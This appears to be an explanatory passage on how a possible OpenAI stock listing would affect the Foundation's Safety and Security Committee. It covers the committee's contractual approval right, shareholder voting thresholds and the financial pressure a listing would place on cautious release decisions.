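OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A listing would not by itself end the committee's rights. The memorandum has no expiry date and makes no exception for a listing. The approval right comes from a contract between the Foundation and the company, and a company's contracts normally continue when its shareholders change.

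New shareholders also could not vote out the committee's members, because the committee belongs to the Foundation, which has no shareholders. They are better protected than the members of Facebook's privacy committee, who need shareholders' votes to stay on the board. A member who also sits on the company's board could lose that seat but remain on the committee.

According to Not For Private Gain, shareholders can remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If new share sales cut the Foundation's stake to 15%, that figure would fall to about 78%. Shareholders could therefore remove directors for being cautious, but the Foundation alone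 would appoint the replacements.

The Foundation could itself weaken the arrangement by giving up its special class of shares, which its board may decide to do. It can appoint the company's directors and veto changes to the company's mission only while it holds those shares. The memorandum does not tie the committee's approval right to the shares, but if the Foundation no longer chose the company's board, the committee would find it harder to get cooperation and might have to go to court to enforce its contract.

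A listing would also make the financial cost of caution visible every day. If investors sold shares because a model was delayed and the price fell by 5%, a $200 billion stake would lose $10 billion. The Foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. Paragraph 8 forbids committee members to consider such losses and gains, but they would still know about them.

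A listing could help in other respects. American securities rules generally require a company to file its important contracts when it sells shares to the public, so investors might finally see the approval right in full. If the Audit & Risk Committee served as the company's audit committee, it would have to meet the stock exchange's independence tests instead of relying on the board's own judgment. Those tests would not apply to the Safety and Security Committee, because the Foundation would remain a separate, unlisted organization.
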